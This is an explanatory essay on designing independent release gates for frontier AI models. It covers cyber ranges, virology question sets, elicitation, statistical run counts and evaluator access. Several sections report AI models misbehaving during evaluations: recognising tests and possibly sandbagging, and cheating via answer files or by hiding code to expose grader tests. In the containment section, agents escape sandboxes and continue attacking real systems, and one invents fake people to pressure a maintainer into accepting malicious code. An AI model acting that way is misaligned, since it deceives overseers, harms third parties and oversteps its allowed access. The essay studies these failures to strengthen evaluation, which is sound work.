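A gate based on short tasks can miss an important difference in capability between two models. The security company Irregular gave short, separate tasks to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 94% for Sol and 100% for Astra on simulated network attacks. But on a long cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded in every attempt that ran to completion. Irregular's results also show why designers should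 score the parts of an attack separately. On tasks about evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, so the newer model had hardly improved at a skill that a range without defenders does not test.

Automatic marking can also make a test less valid. The International Network warns that it steers designers towards abilities that a computer can score easily. In the example, a program can easily check whether the model took control of the target machine, but not whether a competent security team would have noticed the attack an hour earlier. The Network advises evaluators to check automatic marks against human judgments on a representative sample.

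Even a valid score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the result that people get on the same test. Suppose professional security testers complete the mock network in 60% of attempts. A model that scores 15% is then far worse than a professional, and passing it through the gate looks sensible. If the professionals complete the network in only 10% of attempts, the same model outperforms them and still passes. The designer should also test people with the criminals' moderate skills, since the threshold is about replacing a skilled person. If those people complete the network as often as the professionals do, the test does not measure the scarce skill.

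Human baselines are expensive, and existing ones have gaps. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It had few human timings for its six longest tasks, which are the most informative about the strongest models.

### A question set about virology

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) shows the value of a good baseline for a question set. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories and focus on know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. Virologists who were given questions from their own specialisms and allowed to use the internet averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test came out in April 2025, scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists.

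Compared with the specialist baseline, the score of 43.8% is good evidence that the model could answer practical questions that most specialists get wrong, though it would look like a failing mark on its own. That evidence weakens any claim that a weapon is out of reach because the necessary advice is scarce.

The score does not show whether a novice could use the advice, because the test does not cover asking the right question, understanding the answer or carrying out delicate work by hand. In a gate, the test is best used to clear weak models, because a model that scores far below the virologists is unlikely to be a good substitute for one. It cannot clear a model that matches o3, which is now more than a year and a half old. Anthropic cited the same problem with its quick biology tests as one reason for rewriting its policy.

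### A simulated company network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" is close to the mock network in the example. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI says the network has about 20 machines in four sections and estimates, without a measured baseline, that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

Until April 2026 no model had completed the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* then reported that Anthropic's model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later AISI published results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

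| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Result under the example gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Pass |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | Stop |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | Stop |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | Stop |

These counts are so small that a single attempt can change them noticeably. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, exactly at the example gate's cutoff. When choosing the cutoff, a designer also needs to decide how many attempts make a percentage meaningful. The two results for Mythos Preview also show that a test result applies only to the version tested. The newer version doubled the completion rate under the same product name, so a gate has to test the version that the developer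 will release.

The average number of steps completed shows partial progress, which completion counts leave out. Opus 4.6 never finished, so the example gate would record 0%, the same score as a model that could not take the first step, even though Opus 4.6 got halfway on average. Recording steps as well as completions gives a designer early warning that the next model may cross the cutoff.

AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it access. The test range has no active defenders and few defensive tools, and it does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

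That limitation matters more for some threat models than for others. The criminals in the example can choose their victims and will prefer weakly defended ones, so a weakly defended range imitates their targets fairly well. For OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns hardened systems, success on "The Last Ones" is almost irrelevant. The range also starts after the attacker has got in, and the absence of that first step is a problem in both cases.

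AISI tried to remove some of these weaknesses in a harder range called Zero Energy. It spent five months on the work and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The simulated company has separate networks for its offices, administrators and research, and it runs automated protection software. AISI planted no route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every completed attempt with their cyber safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

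Even a perfect score left parts of the example's threshold untested. A set-up error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the results again do not show whether the models could gain a foothold. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: the range had no security team, human or automated, to respond to the attack, one important Windows protection was off, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Irregular found that Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets" in its own tests. This does not contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations tested different systems, but a gate that used the word "hardened" without specifying what it meant would let each side cite the result it preferred.

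Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, though he did not regard the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. His assessment is enough to justify stopping a release under the example gate, because that gate concerns ordinary companies.

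To match the threshold more closely, a designer would start the model outside the network and end the attempt as soon as a human or simulated monitoring team detected and isolated it. AISI already plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside. Starting outside and stopping on detection would lower the scores, and the expert panel behind the 20% figure would have to redo its estimates, because it based them on a mock network without security staff.

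### A trial with novices

A controlled trial measures how much a model helps people, which removes much of the guesswork in inferring this from a test score. Hong and colleagues ran one in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from genetic material. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

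Those models were from roughly the same generation as o3, which had just outscored most virologists on SecureBio's questions. So expert-level answers did not measurably increase the number of novices who could finish the work. This is the best available evidence that a high score on a question set does not prove uplift.

The result is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. With 153 people in two groups, the percentages correspond to about four people who finished with a model and five who finished without. Even if the models had doubled the completion rate, so that ten people finished instead of five, the difference could have been due to chance. The example gate allows at most a doubling, so a trial of this size could miss an effect large enough to matter. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks,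 they estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced success or more than doubled it.

The trial provides evidence about models from mid-2025 and people with little laboratory experience. A gate cannot use it to clear a model from late 2026, and it provides little evidence about teams with professional training, who are the subject of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. A designer could make later trials more informative by choosing tasks that more people can finish, since success rates of 40% and 60% are easier to tell apart than two rates near zero. But easier tasks are further from the feared harm, so choosing them increases statistical power but reduces validity. Trials are also too slow to decide each release. Their main use in a gate is to check, perhaps once a year, whether the cheaper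 tests still predict what people can do.

### Elicitation as a procedure

All of these tests except the trial depend on the evaluator getting the model to perform at its best, which is called elicitation. It starts with a version of the model that has its safeguards turned off, because an evaluator who tests the public version may mistake a refusal for an inability. The developer has to supply this version.

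The evaluator then gives the model suitable tools. For the example gate, these are a computer where it can run commands, the software an intruder would normally use, and a scaffold. A scaffold is the program that passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results and helps the model keep track of a long task. AISI used a simple scaffold for its short tasks and acknowledges that this understates what models can do with a better one.

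Evaluators also set a computing budget, which they measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI limits its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within this limit. It also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

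A low token limit makes sense for tracking trends, but a gate should use a budget that the attacker it guards against could afford. On Zero Energy, the median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6. A criminal group trying to extort a company can spend far more, so a passing result at that budget would not be reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. A criminal could still easily afford that, but it adds up quickly for an evaluator with little time before a release.

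The evaluator also has to adjust the instructions and settings, because wording that suits one model may confuse another. The International Network recommends doing this on separate tasks from those used for the final score. It suggests a few items, perhaps two to five, for exploration, then 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. An evaluator who tunes on the final items may end up with instructions that work only on them, and the score will then overstate the model's general ability. For the example gate, this means building at least one practice network in addition to the one used for the final score. This adds months of work, since each range takes months to build, and AISI itself had only two ranges in May 2026.

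Then the evaluator repeats the attempt, because a model that fails once may succeed the next time. The designer has to specify how to combine the attempts. Suppose a model completes the mock network in 10% of attempts. Its average is below the 20% cutoff, so it passes the gate. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A criminal who can try five companies, or the same company five times without being noticed, may care more about the 41%. The example gate uses the average because the panel of experts chose the 20% cutoff for an average. An evaluator who compared the best of five attempts with the same cutoff would apply a much stricter gate.

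Finally, the evaluator reads the records of the attempts, especially the failures. Some may be refusals that persisted after the safeguards were removed. Others may come from a broken tool, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in how a provider runs the model, which can weaken the model's performance without any visible error. The International Network advises comparing early results with the developer's scores and investigating any large gap. After fixing a fault, the evaluator reruns the affected attempts.

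The designer should decide in advance which attempts to exclude. On Zero Energy, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one attempt by GPT-6 Astra, and AISI did not count it. This was reasonable and did not affect the conclusion. But in a gate, a developer whose model scored just above the cutoff would have a strong reason to blame a few successful attempts on some irregularity. The evaluator could more easily refuse to exclude those attempts if the rules were already set.

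### When a model recognises a test

Even good elicitation may fail if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. The International Network notes that clues in the task can change a model's behaviour. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, but a model that doesn't mention this may still have recognised the test. Environments can also contain more clues than their designers realise. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

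A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. This mainly makes low scores less reliable. A model that completes the mock network in 40% of attempts has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. If it succeeds in only 5%, it may be unable to do better, the elicitation may have been poor, or the model may have held back. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but a designer cannot yet assume that any method will catch every case.

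A gate can still include rules for handling suspicious results. A model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones of the same type deserves a closer look, as does one that performs much worse than its developer's earlier scores suggest. If the records show that the model often identified the exercise as a test, the designer can require the evaluator to treat a low score as inconclusive and repeat the test in a more realistic environment. Because this delays the developer, it gives the developer a reason to help the evaluator build a convincing environment.

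High scores can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. They may find the answer online or use a solution file left in the test environment. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that completes the mock network by finding the answer key has not shown that it can break into a company, and counting the attempt as a success would contribute to a false alarm. But if the model had to break into another system to get the answer, the cheating can be evidence of the feared ability. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of successful attempts too, and to report separately how the model succeeded.

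### Containing the test

In July 2026, models in one of OpenAI's evaluations broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the incident and found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Anthropic responded by searching its records of 141,006 evaluation attempts in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, all involving a test environment run by Irregular. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Of the three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems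 and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 also noted that it was on the live internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

OpenAI disclosed a similar case, again in a misconfigured environment run by Irregular. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a basic weakness in a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise.

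AISI's own incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, to give them the resources of a real attacker, and had switched off some of their safeguards. Between 25 and 28 July it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those attempts an agent acted against real people or organisations, as Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery and judged that it had caused no real-world harm beyond some limited effects.

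These incidents matter for an independent gate because outside evaluators ran the tests in several of them. Having an outsider run a test removes a conflict of interest but does not make the test safer. It may even spread a mistake across developers, since both Anthropic and OpenAI used Irregular's environments and both had models escape onto the internet. The designer should therefore require somebody other than the environment's builder to check that the environment is closed before each round of tests.

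Instructions need the same care. Anthropic's models were wrongly told they were offline, so it was reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. In AISI's case, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Out-Law, citing the institute's technical account, reports this as one of several possible factors. For the example gate, the instructions should name the machines that belong to the exercise and tell the model to stop if a target appears to be real. Such instructions can't replace a closed environment, as the Mythos 5 case shows.

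Someone also has to watch the test while it runs. Anthropic discovered its three incidents only when it went back through old records, while on the last day of a four-day exercise AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Before resuming its riskiest tests, AISI introduced live monitoring, tightened its control of internet access and reconsidered how it designs exercises (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

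Poor containment can also spoil the measurement. One of AISI's agents left instructions and account details in public, and agents in later attempts found and used them. A completion rate is only meaningful if each attempt starts afresh, so an evaluator has to remove whatever earlier attempts left behind, which is hard on the open internet.

Designers can disconnect the test from the internet as a precaution, as AISI did for Zero Energy. But a real intruder can look up documentation and download tools, so a model without them may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands. One compromise is to put copies of the tools and reference material inside the closed environment. The designer will still leave something out, and should account for this before treating a low score as a pass.

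The designer also needs a plan for the period after an accident. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in August and could not resume most of its testing until the end of September. If the example gate relied on a single evaluator, a similar pause would force it either to block every new model for about two months or to let models through untested. A second evaluator with its own range would be expensive, but it would keep the gate working while the first evaluator repaired its environment.

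## Choosing the cutoff score and the number of runs

The 20% in the example gate is a model's true completion rate, the share of runs it would complete in a very long series. An evaluator sees only a short series, and a model with a true rate of 20% will sometimes fail ten times in a row. The designer therefore has to decide how many runs the evaluator makes and how many successes stop the release. Both numbers depend on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

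### What the two errors cost

Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause $500 million of damage through extra intrusions, and holding back a harmless one would cost $50 million in delay. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, given its test results, releasing it has an expected cost of p × $500 million and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $50 million. Releasing is cheaper when p is below 50 / (500 + 50), or about 9%. In general, the limit on p is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed danger. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same formula for approval decisions in factories. The limit is 50% if the two errors cost the same, and about 1% if a missed danger costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.

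In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows how to get from this ratio to a number of runs. The designer starts with the odds that the model is dangerous, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the test results are from a dangerous model than from a harmless one.

Suppose that, in the example, a dangerous model completes the network in 20% of attempts and a harmless one in 5%. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, for the dangerous model and 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, for the harmless one. A designer who began with even odds should now put the chance that the model is dangerous at 15%, still above the 9% limit. After 14 failures in a row, that chance is about 8%, and the model can be released. If a missed danger were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the designer would need 27 failures in a row.

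The number of runs also depends on the starting odds. If the developer's previous model completed the network in 15% of attempts, the designer might start with odds of three to one that the new model is dangerous. Clearing the new model at the original cost ratio would then take 20 clean runs instead of 14. The developer will probably dispute those odds. Nobody can estimate either cost well, but the calculation needs only their ratio.

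### What a few runs can prove

A confidence bound requires no agreement on starting odds. If the true completion rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 10 straight failures the bound is 25.9%, so they do not rule out a true rate of 20%. Thirteen failures lower the bound to 20.6% and 14 lower it to 19.3%, so ruling out 20% takes at least 14 straight failures. Ruling out 5% takes 59. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n.

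When a model succeeds at least once, the evaluator can calculate an exact (Clopper-Pearson) confidence interval for its success rate. AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts for the first version of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. It recorded 6 in 10 for the newer version, which gives about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that these counts alone are not enough to conclude that the newer version is better at this task.

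The more familiar formula, the average plus or minus about two standard errors, is unsuitable for so few runs. For 0 successes in 10, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that ten failures prove the model can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 data points, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

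They recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. In the example, the one-sided Wilson bound falls below 20% after 11 clean runs, and the Bayesian bound, with a uniform prior, after 13. But a model with a true rate of exactly 20% has an 8.6% chance of failing 11 times in a row. If a gate must miss such a model at most 5% of the time, it should therefore use the exact bound, which requires more runs.

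### Who has to prove what

A gate can either stop a model only if the tests show that it is dangerous, or release it only if the tests rule the danger out. Both rules give the same verdict when the evidence is strong, but when it is weak, the first releases the model and the second stops it. The table applies both rules to the 20% limit and gives the one-sided upper bound for results with no successes.

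| Successes | 95% range for the true rate | Stop only if danger is shown | Release only if danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 25.9% | Release | Stop |
| 0 of 14 | 0% to 19.3% | Release | Release |
| 3 of 10 | About 7% to 65% | Release | Stop |
| 6 of 10 | About 26% to 88% | Stop | Stop |

Claude Opus 4.6 had no successes in ten attempts at "The Last Ones". It would pass on its raw score, but if the gate requires proof of safety, at least four more runs would be needed.

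Someone who stops a model only when 95% sure it is dangerous treats a false alarm as about 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Someone who releases a model only when 95% sure it is safe does the reverse. For severe harms, the second weighting is much easier to defend.

Several proposals put the burden of proving safety on the developer. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that regulators should look for positive evidence of safety, not just a lack of clear evidence of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety. Developers can do this with the "inability argument" in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which claims that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and so depends on ruling out the capability to cause that harm.

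Incentives are another reason to make the developer show safety. If the evaluator has to show danger, the developer benefits from a short, weak test, because three or four runs will rarely prove anything. If the developer has to show safety, it wants enough runs to settle the question, and it controls most of what the evaluator needs for them.

The best objection to this burden is that it stops many harmless models. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 runs, and a single success keeps it from passing. More runs largely solve this, because the designer can then tolerate a few successes and still rule out a true rate of 20%.

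| Runs | Most successes that allow release | Chance of passing a model with a true rate of 20% | Chance of stopping a model with a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 51% |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 30% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 19% |
| 100 | 13 | 4.7% | Under 0.1% |

With 100 runs, the gate in effect stops models that score 14% or more, although the limit on the true rate is still 20%. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $429, and at that price 100 runs would cost about $43,000. That is little compared with the cost of delaying a commercial model. An evaluator with enough computers can run copies of the network in parallel.

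A better test can also reduce the number of runs needed. Kaur points out that how much a failure tells us depends on how differently dangerous and harmless models perform. If a dangerous model completed a different network in 90% of attempts and a harmless one in 10%, two failures would shift the odds toward harmless by a factor of 81. The same shift would take about 26 failures on the original network.

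### More runs or more networks

All these calculations concern one network. Running it 100 times gives a precise estimate of how often the model can break into that network, but little information about how the model would do on another, where breaking in may depend on a different flaw. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing sections, so even similar skills did not transfer reliably. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

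*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, formally separates a model's accuracy on the fixed items in a test from its accuracy on the broader population of similar items. The estimate for the broader population has a wider interval because it also accounts for which items happened to be in the test. A gate should use this estimate because criminals will attack networks other than the evaluator's.

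Repeated runs on the same network can overstate the evidence, and a standard correction called the design effect estimates by how much. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs on each network and ρ measures how alike the results on one network are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If an evaluator makes 10 runs on each of five networks and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 50 runs carry about as much information as nine independent ones. By this approximation, a sixth network may add more information than another 50 runs on the first five.

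But networks take months to build, so before building more, the designer should find out whether scores vary mainly between networks or between runs on the same network. NIST gives the example of two groups of questions on which a set of models averaged about 83%. In one group, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder for them than others. In the other, the questions were closer in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. The first pattern calls for more questions, which here means more networks, and the second calls for more runs.

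Runs also have to be independent. If an evaluator changes the instructions after each failure based on what went wrong, the runs together count as one long attempt. Kaur considers counting them separately the most likely way to misuse these formulas in the evaluator's favour.

### How scoring rules can decide the verdict

A verdict can also depend on what the evaluator counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours.

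GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the final one. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
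|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

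Suppose a gate stopped models with a time horizon of 60 hours or more. If cheating counted as failure, the model would pass, since the whole interval lies below 60 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would leave the result inconclusive, and counting them as successes would put the model far above the limit. The result would therefore depend on how cheating was scored, and the developer would have an obvious reason to prefer counting it as failure.

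In the example gate, suppose a model completes the network without cheating once in ten attempts, finds a leftover answer file twice and fails seven times. Its score is 10% if the two cheating attempts count as failures, 12.5% if the evaluator discards them and 30% if they count as successes. A reasonable rule is to remove the file and rerun both attempts, which keeps the planned number of runs. If the model had to break into a protected machine to get the file, the attempt should count as a success. The evaluator should still publish the score under all three treatments, so that readers can see how much the rule affects it.

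### A margin for imperfect elicitation

The calculations so far allow for chance but assume that the evaluator elicited the model's best performance. The computing budget alone can make a large difference to the score. According to The Decoder, models in an AISI study solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

A designer can estimate the shortfall with a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. Suppose specialists with ample time got the control model to complete the network in 60% of attempts, but the evaluator's standard procedure gets only 30%, about half the specialists' rate. To stop models that could reach 20% with specialists, the designer has to set the limit on the measured rate at 10%.

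Because of this margin, the evaluator must rule out a success rate of 10%, which takes 29 runs without a success instead of 14. With 100 runs, the evaluator can tolerate only 4 successes instead of 13, so a model with a measured success rate of 5% has a 56% chance of being stopped. The developer can reduce these false alarms by helping the evaluator elicit the model's capabilities better, which would justify a smaller margin.

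The estimate may be wrong if the new model responds to the procedure differently from the control, especially if it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. A multiplier also cannot correct a score of zero. AISI found that no model could complete "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 20 million, an evaluator could have recorded hundreds of failed runs for a model that succeeded regularly at 100 million. The budget therefore has to be adequate before a margin is useful, and the evaluator can check this by testing the model at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest, the designer should raise the budget or, if that is impossible, widen the margin.

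This margin covers only what the test misses in today's model. A designer who expects the model to improve before the next test needs a separate allowance for that improvement.

### Combining tests and using a cheap screen

An average across test ranges can hide a high success rate on one of them. If AISI had made ten attempts on each of its two ranges with the first version of Mythos Preview, 3 successes on one and 0 on the other would have averaged 15%. A gate that used the average would have passed a model that completed one company network in 30% of attempts. An attacker who can choose the target will choose the network the model is good at. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk and averages to describe typical performance.

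For the example gate, this means that a model has to pass on every network separately, which raises the number of false alarms. With 30 runs and at most 2 successes allowed on each network, a harmless model with a true success rate of 5% has a 19% chance of being stopped on any one network and a 46% chance of being stopped on at least one of three. With 100 runs on each network, the risk remains negligible.

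When tests cover successive steps of an attack, the designer should score the whole attack and use the separate steps only as early warning. A model that always gets into a network and always moves through it, but never escapes the defenders, averages 67% over the three steps even though it never completes an attack.

A cheap screen can save most of this expense for weak models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may start with part of a question set and run the rest only if the first results come close to an area of concern. The screen's cutoff should be much stricter than the final test's, because a false alarm costs only a full test, perhaps $43,000, while a dangerous model that the screen clears never reaches the full test. If the screen catches 90% of dangerous models and the full test catches 95% of those it receives, the two together catch 85.5%. The designer can check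 the screen by occasionally giving the full test to a model that the screen has cleared.

### Fixing the rules before the first run

Every choice described so far can change a verdict, so the designer has to make all of them before anyone sees a result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that disagreements about a threshold do far less damage during design than during the final assessment. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and draft the results report, before they start work on the model.

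Adding runs after seeing the results can weaken the gate, even when the change looks harmless. Suppose an evaluator plans 14 runs with no successes permitted, sees one success, and agrees to the developer's request for eight more runs because 1 success in 22 would also pass. If a second success appears, the evaluator extends the test to 30 runs, with two successes permitted. Each of these plans, used alone, would pass a model with a true success rate of 20% less than 5% of the time. Moving to the next plan whenever the model fails raises that chance to nearly 9%. Extra runs are legitimate if the designer planned for them and lowered the permitted number of successes accordingly.

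For the example gate, the written rules should cover at least:

- the exact version of the model, its tools and the token budget for each run;
- the number of networks, the number of runs on each and the most successes that allow a release;
- the confidence level, the method of calculating the bound and who bears the burden of proof;
- how to score cheating, refusals and runs that break down;
- the elicitation margin and the control model behind it;
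- what happens after an inconclusive result, including how many further runs the developer may request.

The evaluator can still make a few trial runs to find broken tools, provided the results of these runs do not count. The designer can also publish a sealed copy of the rules so that others can later check that nobody changed them.

### When the tests cannot rule out danger

A developer can act on an inconclusive result, as OpenAI did with Astra. When OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all of its agentic uses for risky actions, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests. OpenAI confirmed 25 days later that Astra had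 reached the Critical level.

OpenAI was right to treat the open question as a provisional yes, because the precautions were in place while it looked for better evidence. But in its August announcement, it set no deadline for a decision and did not specify which results would clear the model. This mattered little once the further tests pointed to danger, but if they had also been ambiguous, OpenAI could have decided for itself when it had seen enough.

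An independent gate should include "cannot rule out" as a formal verdict with its own consequences. In the example, the model would stay unreleased, and the developer could accept the stop or pay for the further runs the written rules allow. If the result was still inconclusive after a fixed period, say six weeks, the model would stay unreleased until the developer offered new evidence.

The new evidence has to address the cause of the doubt. More runs help if the interval is too wide, and a repaired environment helps if the model cheated. Neither helps if the experts disagree about whether 10% or 40% on the mock network corresponds to real danger. When its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That was a reasonable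 judgment, but if a gate allows such evidence, its rules have to state beforehand which kinds count, or the developer can offer whatever looks reassuring.

Testing alone becomes impractical when successes are very rare. According to Kaur, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a success, which would cost nearly $1.3 million at $429 each. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such runs. When the true rate of harm is too low to rule out with a feasible number of runs, Kaur recommends that evaluators require other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

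## Getting access to an unreleased model

Before release, the model runs only on computers the developer controls, so the evaluator can test only what the developer provides. An evaluator given a filtered version for a few days, with a low query limit, could follow every written rule about runs and cutoffs and still pass a dangerous model.

### What the evaluator needs

For a verdict on the example gate, the developer has to supply six things.

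| What the evaluator needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The version that the developer will release | The verdict describes a different model |
| A version with its safeguards off | A refusal looks like an inability |
| The model's written reasoning, unedited | The evaluator cannot tell an honest failure from a broken tool or deliberate underperformance |
| Enough queries | There are too few runs to rule out a 20% completion rate, or the runs stop before the model has finished |
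| The developer's own test results | The evaluator does not notice that the developer's engineers got a much higher score |
| Time | The evaluator cannot tune the instructions, find faults and repeat the spoiled runs |

The first and last items conflict because developers adjust a model until shortly before its release, so the version that matters most arrives last. The evaluator can partly solve this by tuning the instructions and fixing the tools on an earlier version, then doing the scored runs on the final one. The developer has to leave that version unchanged until the test ends. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders need stable access to the same model to repeat an evaluation. If a developer installed an update after the 50th of 100 runs, the score would combine results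 from two models, with too few runs of either.

The number of queries an evaluator can make can determine the verdict. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, so 100 attempts would use about 7.3 billion. Completing them in four days would take more than 21,000 tokens a second. A rate limit that an ordinary customer never notices could leave the evaluator with only a handful of runs.

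Time is equally limited. GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two models that AISI ran on this range, took a median of 42.6 hours per attempt. On 25 copies of the network running in parallel, 100 attempts would take about a week. In four days each copy could host only two attempts, so the evaluator would need 50 copies to complete 100 attempts and would have no time left for anything else.

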